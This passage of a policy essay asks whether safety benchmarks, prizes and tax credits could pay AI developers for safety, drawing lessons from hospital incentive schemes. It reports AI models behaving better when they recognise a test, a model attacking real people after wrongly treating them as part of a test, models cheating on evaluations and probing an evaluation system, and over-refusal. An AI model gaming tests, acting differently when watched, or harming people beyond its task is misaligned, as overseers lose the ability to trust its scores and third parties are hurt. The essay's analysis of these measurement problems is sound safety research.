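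Motivation crowd-out is harder to measure than missed blood tests, and most of the evidence comes from asking clinicians. Ho and colleagues cite several interview studies in which staff at British practices felt that the framework drew attention away from care it did not pay for and from patients' own concerns. These complaints describe lost attention more than lost motivation, since a doctor can run out of time without becoming less dedicated.

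Morales and colleagues cite research in richer and poorer countries in which health workers thought that ending payments had damaged motivation and quality. Those workers had also lost income, which could alone have made them unhappy. British doctors' morale fell while the framework was in place, but so did practices' income after inflation, and interviews can't separate the framework's effect on morale from that of falling income.

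Behavior is a stricter test. If payment has weakened motivation, performance should fall below its original level when payment ends. Screening for problem drinking in English practices fits this pattern. According to Morales and colleagues, payments introduced in 2008 brought no improvement, and when they ended in 2015, screening fell below its 2008 level. But much else could have changed in seven years, including how busy practices were.

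In the American trial of payments for blood pressure care, by contrast, performance stayed above its original level after the payments stopped. British practices also treated many more patients than full payment required, so the framework had not led them to work only for money.

Ho and colleagues found that scores fell more when payment ended than they had risen when it began. For indicators with data on both, the median gain after three years was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9. The two figures have different baselines, which could explain the gap even if payment did not crowd out motivation. Care was already improving when the payments began, so the gain counts only what they added to that trend. Scores were steady when the payments ended, so the whole fall counts as a loss. Lost motivation may still be part of the explanation.

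### When other care gains and when it loses

Unpaid care seems to improve when the paid work teaches a clinician something that also helps other patients. The best examples are the doctors who treated many Advancing Quality patients and the practices that extended their smoking advice to patients they weren't paid to advise. In the multitask model, these are complementary tasks. The benefit seems limited to the clinicians who do the paid work, since Britteon et al. found no sign that it reached those clinicians' colleagues.

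Care that is not paid for is more likely to suffer when it competes with paid work for a limited resource, such as hospital equipment or the time of nursing home staff. AI developers also have a limited number of safety researchers. If a prize for a benchmark score led a company to move them away from investigating unfamiliar risks, the score could rise while that research suffered.

A payer can reduce this competition by providing more staff or training as well as a reward. The effects of support may also last longer than those of payment. Morales and colleagues describe a trial of alcohol screening in which some practices received training and support and some received payments for 12 weeks. After nine months, the training and support still had a benefit, but the payments did not. In three other programs where quality held up after payments ended, the payments had been part of a wider effort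 to improve care.

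## Whether AI safety benchmarks are fit to pay on

A patient gets aspirin even if the hospital orders it only to earn a bonus. But when an AI model refuses a dangerous request in a test, it protects nobody, because the request came from a tester. The test result is useful only if the model behaves the same way with real users, so a payer who rewards benchmark scores depends even more than Medicare does on the link between the score and the goal.

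### How a benchmark produces a score

HarmBench, a commonly used safety benchmark, is a list of 410 harmful behaviors that break laws or social norms. Testers ask a model to carry out each one, often with a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get round the model's training to refuse. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used several kinds of jailbreak, including 1,405 templates that people had written. They scored each model by the share of attacks that failed:

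safety score = failed attacks ÷ attempted attacks

If a model complies with 41 of 410 harmful requests, it scores 90%. A stronger jailbreak would lower the score without any change in the model, so a high score means little if the attack was weak. Each answer also has to be judged harmful or harmless, often by another AI model.

AI judges also score some of the tests that developers run today. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, audits a new model by running it through many simulated situations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, describes one part of the audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10 on traits of concern. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts rated 6 or higher. If a payer rewarded a lower share, a developer would earn money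 for lowering a transcript's rating from 6 to 5 but not from 10 to 6, much as a medical practice earns nothing for an improvement that still falls short of a threshold.

Some newer benchmarks draw on real use. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. AISI based it on how real users ask, in five languages and in text and speech. This approach works for a question people ask every day, but nobody has a similar record of how AI catastrophes begin.

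Benchmarks also leave out whole areas of safety. Ren and colleagues could not include research on making models' reasoning transparent, or on finding hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model, because neither area had well-established benchmarks. A prize for scores on existing benchmarks would pay nothing for that research.

Developers supply many of the scores themselves. When the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). These tests measured ability, and a developer has little reason to hide a good result on them. If payment depended on safety scores that developers reported, the payer would be in the same position as Medicare when nursing homes reported their own patients' falls.

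### Safety scores that measure general ability

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results into one capability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order.

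| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −31% |
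| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three benchmarks in the table tracked capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

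A benchmark that correlates highly with capability is a poor basis for payment, even when it measures something that matters to users, such as how often a model repeats falsehoods. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, which it already wants to do. The payer would be paying for a result it would have got anyway, as with newborn survival in Karnataka. It would also be subsidizing capability, which some supporters of a subsidy want to offset.

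Benchmarks at the bottom of the table have the opposite problem, because they favor less capable models. The easiest way to do well on WMDP is to build a model that knows very little, so a prize open to everyone could go to a model that was never capable enough to be dangerous.

A payer could try to adjust for capability, as Medicare adjusts for how sick patients are, by comparing a model's safety score with the score expected at its level of capability. Suppose a developer's score on a truthfulness test rises from 70 to 80, but models as capable as the new one typically score 80. The new model does no better than expected, so the developer gets no bonus.

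This correction is right for truthfulness but would be a mistake for dangerous knowledge. Hospitals don't choose how sick their patients are, but developers do choose how capable to make their models. If the payer excused a model for knowing more about biological weapons because it knew more about everything, the model's score would improve without the model being any less dangerous.

Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good either, because a test that measured nothing would also have one. The models they tested are now badly out of date and ranged from tiny to fairly large. Companies competing for a prize would have models much closer in ability, so capability would probably explain less of the difference between their scores.

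The correlations can also change over time. ANLI, a set of questions chosen because the leading models of the day got them wrong, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. A payer would have to recheck its measures regularly, as CMS and NHS England have had to.

None of these correlations shows whether a model with a good score does less harm in use. Testing that requires predicting a model's behavior before release and comparing the prediction with what happens. OpenAI tried this in June 2026 by simulating a model's deployment, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a forum essay, OpenAI's predictions of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the forecast was 30 incidents per million messages, the real figure might be 20 or 45.

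That is accurate enough to detect a large improvement, and it is better evidence than a benchmark score. But the method could only measure incidents that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. An incident that occurs once in ten million messages would be too rare for it to measure, yet would happen 100 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages a day. The harms that most concern supporters of a subsidy are probably rarer still.

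### Choosing the best result and training for the test

The best-documented dispute about gaming an AI test concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. It measures how much people like a model's answers, and isn't a safety test. Users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

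*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately before publishing one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after concluding that users were seeing one of its models too rarely.

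They tested the advantage by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but this error is also why private testing helps a company get a higher score. Each score had a margin of about ±21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, a company that entered ten identical copies and kept the best score would gain about 16 points on average from luck alone, or about 21 with 27 copies.

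The gain doesn't last if people keep voting, because the chosen model is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the new votes. LMArena estimates that the best of 50 versions would score about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, and that this error would shrink to zero as votes accumulated. It also argues that helping companies find their best version is good. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that LMArena's first reply skipped the main issue, that companies could publish only their best score.

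LMArena's defense works for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but a prize paid on a single score ends the voting when luck affects the score most. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Hospitals have less room to exploit it because they can't repeat the same year 27 times and submit the best result.

A developer can also submit a model that differs from the one it sells. The version of Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard had been customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" and that LMArena was changing its policies as a result. Submitting a different model is easier than selecting healthier patients, which requires a hospital to turn people away.

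A developer can also raise a model's score without a copy of the test questions, by training on similar ones. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and doesn't measure performance on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but most safety benchmarks are more like ArenaHard than like the live leaderboard.

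Models can cheat on benchmarks, and so can their developers. AISI has found models trying to cheat in its evaluations, and regards its counts as lower bounds because its detector may miss cases. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model set off a security alert by trying to get into the evaluation system. A payer would have to check how a model reached its score, even if the developer had acted honestly.

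### Refusing too much

On a test containing only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Developers don't go that far, but training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that look similar. It might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". This is called over-refusal. It is the closest AI equivalent of surgeons turning patients away to lower their death rates, and a benchmark like HarmBench does not detect it.

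Suppose Model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 97% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Suppose also that 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of harmful requests | 90% | 97% |
| Harmful requests answered | 100 | 30 |
| Harmless requests refused | 19,980 | 199,800 |

Model B prevents 70 harmful answers but makes about 180,000 extra refusals, or roughly 2,600 for each harmful answer prevented. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests were about making nerve gas, but not if they were about writing insults, and the score would be 97% either way.

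Customers dislike being refused, which limits how much a developer can make a model it sells refuse. This limit doesn't apply to a model entered only for a prize, and it is weaker for subjects few customers ask about, such as virology, where over-refusal would mostly inconvenience a small number of scientists.

Over-refusal is one of the easier problems to fix. A payer can include harmless requests in the test and subtract points for refusing them. The payer then has to decide how many of these refusals should count as much as one harmful answer, which is a value judgment that no benchmark can settle.

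### When the model recognizes the test

Hospital staff know that CMS is scoring them, and they may try harder with patients who count toward the score. But being counted does not itself affect whether a heart attack patient survives. An AI model, by contrast, may be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to real use.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

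Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. A transcript scores 6 or higher for test recognition only if the judge finds that the recognition shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction, and without those estimates nobody can correct the safety scores.

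Even a fixed tendency to behave better in tests can make scores misleading over time. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. Then

measured rate = share of tests recognized × 1% + share not recognized × 10%

If the model recognizes half of its tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is 5.5%. If a later version recognizes 90% of them, the rate falls to 1.9%, although both versions misbehave equally often with real users. A payer would reward the later version's developer for a safety improvement that didn't happen. If models get better at recognizing tests as they become more capable, safety scores will tend to improve even when behavior with real users doesn't.

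Believing that it is in a test can also make a model look worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated reruns of the situation, in which the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In the original incident, the belief that nobody was real was false, which counts against the argument that a model with that belief has done nothing wrong.

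Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Both organizations know these models well and have studied the incident closely, so a prize committee with only the scores would be much less likely to tell the two explanations apart.

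### What a full assessment adds

Anthropic relies on much more than test scores to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of risk, including misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. For misalignment alone, Anthropic argues for eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that the company would probably catch serious misbehavior before it did lasting damage. The evidence includes test results, but also experience with earlier models, details of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and descriptions of how it monitors its staff's use of the models.

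The best guess in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

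A payer needs to know why a model is low-risk, because a safety subsidy is meant to buy better safeguards and training. If the model is safe because it is weak, the payer has bought nothing, and the safety will disappear as the developer makes the model stronger. A benchmark score can't distinguish a weak model from one with good safeguards and training, or show how well a company monitors its models.

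The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

Reviewers with more access have also reached mixed verdicts. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from AI automating research was low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

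METR also thinks that assessing one model at release is the wrong approach for misalignment. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising. Company-wide assessment would cover models used only internally, which a prize for a public model would miss.

These assessments are far more informative than a benchmark, but they are hard to turn into a payment formula because they end in a reasoned judgment. A careful reviewer may agree with a company's conclusion while rejecting much of its argument. A funder could still pay according to the reviewer's verdict, but the payment would then depend on who chose the reviewer and what the reviewer was allowed to see.

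### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

Some differences between hospitals and AI developers make AI harder to measure, while others give the payer advantages that Medicare has never had.

| | Hospitals | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that matters most | Deaths and complications, common enough to count | Catastrophes, too rare to count |
| Cases | Each patient is different and is treated once | The same test can run thousands of times |
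| Comparison | Needs adjustment for how sick patients are | Every model can face identical tests |
| Secrecy | Hospitals know the measures in advance | The payer can hide the questions and replace them |
| Effect of measurement | A patient's survival doesn't depend on being counted | A model may behave differently in a test |

Testers can give every AI model the same test, which is a large advantage over measuring hospitals. Much of the dispute over hospital penalties is about whether hospitals with poor or very sick patients are compared fairly, and AI tests avoid this problem almost entirely. Testers can also remove much of the luck from a result by repeating the test. They can put a question to a model 100 times in an afternoon, while a surgeon may take a year to perform 100 operations.

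Even so, testing can't easily show that a rare harm is rare enough. If a model passes all of n independent tests, a statistician can usually conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 3/n. A model could therefore get a perfect score on HarmBench's 410 behaviors and still have a failure rate of 0.7%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million passes in a row. Automated testing makes that feasible, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

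Refreshing a test becomes expensive once good questions are hard to write. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. Premier's hospitals took years to reach the point where they had little room left to improve, but AI models can become too capable for a test to measure between one release and the next.

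### Defenses with evidence behind them

Retesting the winner on new questions is the simplest protection against luck and private selection, and both LMArena's analysis and ordinary statistics support it. After the dispute, LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including publishing every score and limiting companies to perhaps three private versions at a time. A prize could adopt both of these rules and also require the tested model to be the one that customers use.

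Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on the test itself. But the ArenaHard experiment suggests secrecy gives much less protection if the developer can guess the kind of questions. The payer would need to change the kind of question as well as the wording.

The evidence is better for letting skilled people attack the model however they choose. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how AISI testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Developers can't train for specific questions because the testers have no fixed list. Ren and colleagues' results also favor this approach, because scores on jailbreak tests did not rise with capability the way scores on older,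 fixed sets of trick questions did.

AISI's testers still broke through the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert effort are also a rough measure, because they depend on who is trying. The improvement is good for safety, but it only weakly supports a subsidy, since developers made it without a government bonus.

Checking forecasts against real use, as OpenAI did, is the closest AI equivalent of checking a hospital's process score against its death rate. It works for common problems, but the data belong to the developer, so a payer would need access or would have to rely on a trusted person who has it.

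Existing defenses are weakest against models that recognize when they are being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behavior deserves less weight if the model suspected a test. A payer who accepted both points would have more reason to withhold money after a bad result than to award it after a good one.

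## Prizes for AI safety results

With a prize, a funder pays for a result instead of choosing researchers in advance and giving them grants. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile desert course. No vehicle finished, so DARPA kept its money and doubled the prize. In 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours.

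An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a specification, or to add to the price that other buyers pay. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had been immunized. Unlike a prize, which usually goes to the first or best entrant, a commitment can pay several suppliers, and the payments grow as they deliver more.

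Hospital bonuses and prizes are both paid after the work is done, but hospitals get bonuses every year, on top of their regular income. A prize is paid only once, and the losing teams bear their own costs. If ten teams each spend $200,000 competing for a $1 million prize and have equal chances of winning, the average team gets back $100,000, half of what it spent. A team therefore needs another reason to enter, such as fame or future contracts.

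Spending was even more out of proportion to the prize in the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for private spaceflight. Its 26 teams spent more than $100 million, or nearly $4 million each, on a prize worth about $385,000 per team. The spending that supporters of prizes often call leverage was still a cost to somebody, and the teams must have solved many of the same problems separately.

### The case for AI safety prizes

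In the July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed, success is easy to check, and publicity helps. A funder that can predict the winner should give that team a grant instead. If checking is hard, the judges need a lot of time and the losers will dispute the result.

Delaney acknowledges that entrants will exploit badly written rules, and that even good rules may draw people away from more important work. Teams also keep their early results secret, so they duplicate each other's efforts, and some of the best candidates can't afford to work for a year on the chance of being paid. Delaney suggests adding smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results, and grants for people who need money up front.

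These conditions suit some parts of AI safety much better than others.

| Field | Possible target | Delaney's view |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying how computers are used | A device that limits a data center to running AI models, so that it can't train them | Most promising, because a funder can specify it in detail |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | A weak model that catches a strong one's malicious actions | In between |
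| Interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) | Finding a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model | Suitable for some problems, but the field may change direction |
| Alignment | A solution to alignment, or to a narrow part of it | Probably too hard to specify |
| AI policy | A good policy project | Poor fit, because quality is subjective |

For the control target, Delaney would require the weak model to catch malicious actions with a minimum reliability and limited computing power. The rules would also need to limit false alarms, because a model that flags every action catches every malicious one.

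A funder can have a panel of experts judge alignment work instead of specifying in advance what would win a prize. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable only when a diverse panel agrees that researchers have solved alignment. He prefers rewards for smaller advances, since progress will probably be gradual. But judging takes up experts' time, and entrants may learn to please the judges instead of doing the best work.

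One reader replied with a proposal to award prizes in hindsight. Ten juries would judge each of ten years, the first a year later and the last ten years later. Each time, the jury would award $10 million to whoever had most made things go well in the year being judged, for a total of 100 awards and $1 billion. This is closer to paying for outcomes than most AI proposals, and it could reward work whose value took years to become clear. But a jury would have to guess what would have happened without the winner, and researchers have struggled to make similar estimates for hospitals, even with millions of patient records.

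Another reader disputed Delaney's claim that a funder with very high investment returns does better to pay a prize later than a grant now, perhaps by a factor of more than two. The reader answered that if everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values $1 million now as much as $2 million in a year. That seems right, and it may understate the problem, because a researcher without savings can't invest and still has to pay rent while working. The funder gains only if its investments do better than the entrants' alternatives.

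A second 2026 proposal calls for an AI safety prize of $100 million or more. It argues that money for AI safety is about to grow much faster than the number of people who can assess grants, which it estimates at 30 to 60 worldwide. A prize would let people qualify for money without knowing any of these assessors. However, the proposal doesn't name a target, only that it should be hard to reach and easy for outsiders to understand. If the target needs expert judges, there will again be too few people to assess the entries.

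### What funders have paid for

SafeBench, a competition run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, paid for new benchmarks to measure AI safety rather than for high scores. It attracted nearly 100 entries and awarded $250,000 in 2025, with three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its results were to evaluate.

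One of the top winners, AgentDojo, tests whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. Another, Cybench, is a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. The US and UK governments' AI institutes and Anthropic have all used Cybench to test leading models, so at least one winner proved useful.

Some of the winning benchmarks would still be poor targets for a later prize for scores on them. Like WMDP, Cybench measures a dangerous ability, so a prize for a low score would favor weak models. SafeBench avoided this problem by rewarding the people who built the benchmarks.

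It is less clear how much of this work the prize caused. The prize money came to about $2,500 per entry, far less than it costs to build a serious benchmark. Most entrants probably wanted to publish one anyway, and the prize may mainly have brought their work more attention.

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a contest that paid for a result. They planted a hidden trigger in an AI model and, as Delaney describes, offered $50,000 for working out what it was. Because the organizers knew the answer, they could check entries without a panel. But entrants knew there was a trigger to find, so success in such a contest is weaker evidence that a method would find a problem nobody had planted.

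*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) reports on a newer prize, in which the nonprofit SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million to non-government bodies that get frontier AI labs to help inspect one another. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as theft from a lab or data escaping from a closed test system. The investor Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two that other funders give, up to another $5 million.

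An independent auditor would lead each inspection, and a rival lab would supply experts and computing power as the auditor's contractor. The auditor's independence matters a lot because two labs that inspect each other have a reason to be lenient. Paying for these inspections is close to paying a hospital for a process measure. A funder can easily confirm that an inspection took place, but not that it was thorough.

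### How far the hospital evidence applies

Premier paid hospitals by rank, which left most of them with little chance of a bonus. Similarly, a prize for the top score leaves all but one entrant with nothing. A small research group that expects a frontier developer to win has little reason to enter. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the frontier companies, partly because cash motivates them more. That would help small groups but leave the developers' incentives unchanged.

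A prize for reaching a fixed target can have several winners, but it gives nobody a financial reason to exceed the target. If a funder pays for a monitor that catches 99% of attacks, it may get 99% and no more. But British family doctors treated more patients than full payment required, so people who care about the work may go past the target, while a company that enters only for the money would probably stop there.

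American nursing homes improved on published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. A large prize could similarly draw safety researchers away from subjects without a prize. SafeBench was too small to draw many away, but a $100 million prize could, especially if its target suited people already doing valuable safety work.

Other hospital findings apply poorly to prizes, because prizes pay for discoveries rather than routine care. Hospital staff have to give aspirin to each new heart attack patient, so care can slip when the bonuses end, but researchers need to discover a method only once, and others can use it after the prize money is gone. Medicare's bonuses also mostly rewarded steps that doctors already knew about, so their weak results are little evidence of whether money can help researchers find something new.

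But the evidence for prizes is also thin. It consists largely of famous successes, with no comparison group to show what would have happened without the prizes. Some prizes expire without a winner, as the Google Lunar XPRIZE did after its teams had invested more than $420 million.

### A proof and a benchmark score as targets

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. A separate program, the proof checker, checks every step of the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

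The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they restated each test's expected result as a property to prove. The program had to exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. A proof covers all of those inputs, of which a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction.

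Anthropic's work on formally verifying existing software with AI took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. A proof checker can judge contest entries of that length, which nobody could read. Anthropic is also publishing specifications it could not prove, and a funder could offer prizes for proving them.

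Suppose a funder instead offers a prize for the top score on a public safety benchmark with 410 harmful requests. Two equally safe models each have a 5% chance of complying with any one request. Luck alone will separate their scores by more than a percentage point about half the time, and one developer will get all the money. Repeating the test would make luck matter less.

| | Proof that a library can't crash | Top score on a public benchmark |
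|---|---|---|
| How a judge decides | Runs the proof checker | Compares scores |
| Many private attempts | Can't make a false claim pass | Let an entrant pick a lucky result |
| Entrants know the target | They work on the right problem | They can train for the test |
| Who can win | Anyone whose proof passes, if the funder allows several winners | The leader, even by a tiny margin |
| Main weakness | The property may be the wrong one | The score may not carry over to real use |

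The proof is the better target for a prize, but a single payment wouldn't keep the software safe. A proof about one compiled program may not apply after the program's code changes, so someone has to check or redo it. An advance market commitment could pay for this routine work library by library. The funder would have to choose the libraries, or suppliers would pick the easiest ones, much as some surgeons preferred healthier patients.

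### A correct proof of the wrong property

A password-checking library could be proven never to crash and still accept any password. Accepting any password is a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks unstated rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The proofs for the 123 libraries also assume a single-threaded program on a model of one type of chip. As OpenNET points out, they don't cover faults caused by running several threads at once, loading other code during use, or misbehaving hardware.

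The danger is greater if entrants write their own specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a non-negative answer, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested an existing method in which an AI model writes simple programs for a verifier to check. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% stated no condition that the output had to meet, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written definition of the task. The method wasn't designed to prove that outputs were right, and the researchers caution that a proof without such a reference can still be meaningful. But a funder who paid for every "verified" program would have paid mostly for proofs that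 don't show whether the answer is correct. In the researchers' own system, which requires such a reference, 11% to 15% of verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, works in this field, but independent writers agree on the basic point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but still doesn't feel confident in a system just because someone has formally verified it.

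A funder should therefore write the specification itself and publish it early enough for critics to find gaps. For some software, a good specification already exists. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard, which is a much stronger result than showing that the code can't crash. Engineers wrote that standard to specify exactly what the software should do. Nobody has written anything comparable for how an AI model should behave in every situation, so a funder who wants to reward progress on alignment will still need judges.

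## Tax incentives for AI safety

Unlike a prize, a tax credit pays part of the cost of research whether or not it succeeds. The government therefore doesn't have to define success in advance, but it must decide which research counts as safety research.

### The two proposals

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 2025 memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before and publish the findings, except for details that could endanger security. The developer would also have to keep a public responsible scaling policy, which explains how it will manage the risks of its models as they become more capable. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give Congress a reason to review it.

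The memo lists eight kinds of qualifying research, including alignment and protection against attacks. The list also includes data privacy and human-AI collaboration, which a developer might study anyway to improve its products. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on AI has to be matched to a specific harm. This credit is too broad by that standard.

The condition about scaling policies would change little at the largest companies. Haykel notes in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have such policies.

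In their 2026 article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for safety research, a tax credit for customers who buy secure AI products, and a rule that would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also included escalating tax penalties.

The model for the research credit is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidized research on rare diseases. Arbel points out in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed what they spent it on. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases followed. But the act also gave each successful drug seven years without direct competition, so we can't attribute all of them to the credit. Checking that a drug treats a rare disease is also much easier than checking that a research project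 makes AI safer.

Neither proposal seems to have become a bill. Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget package. In February 2026, two House members introduced an AI tax credit in the *AI Workforce Training Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but it would subsidize training for workers, not safety research.

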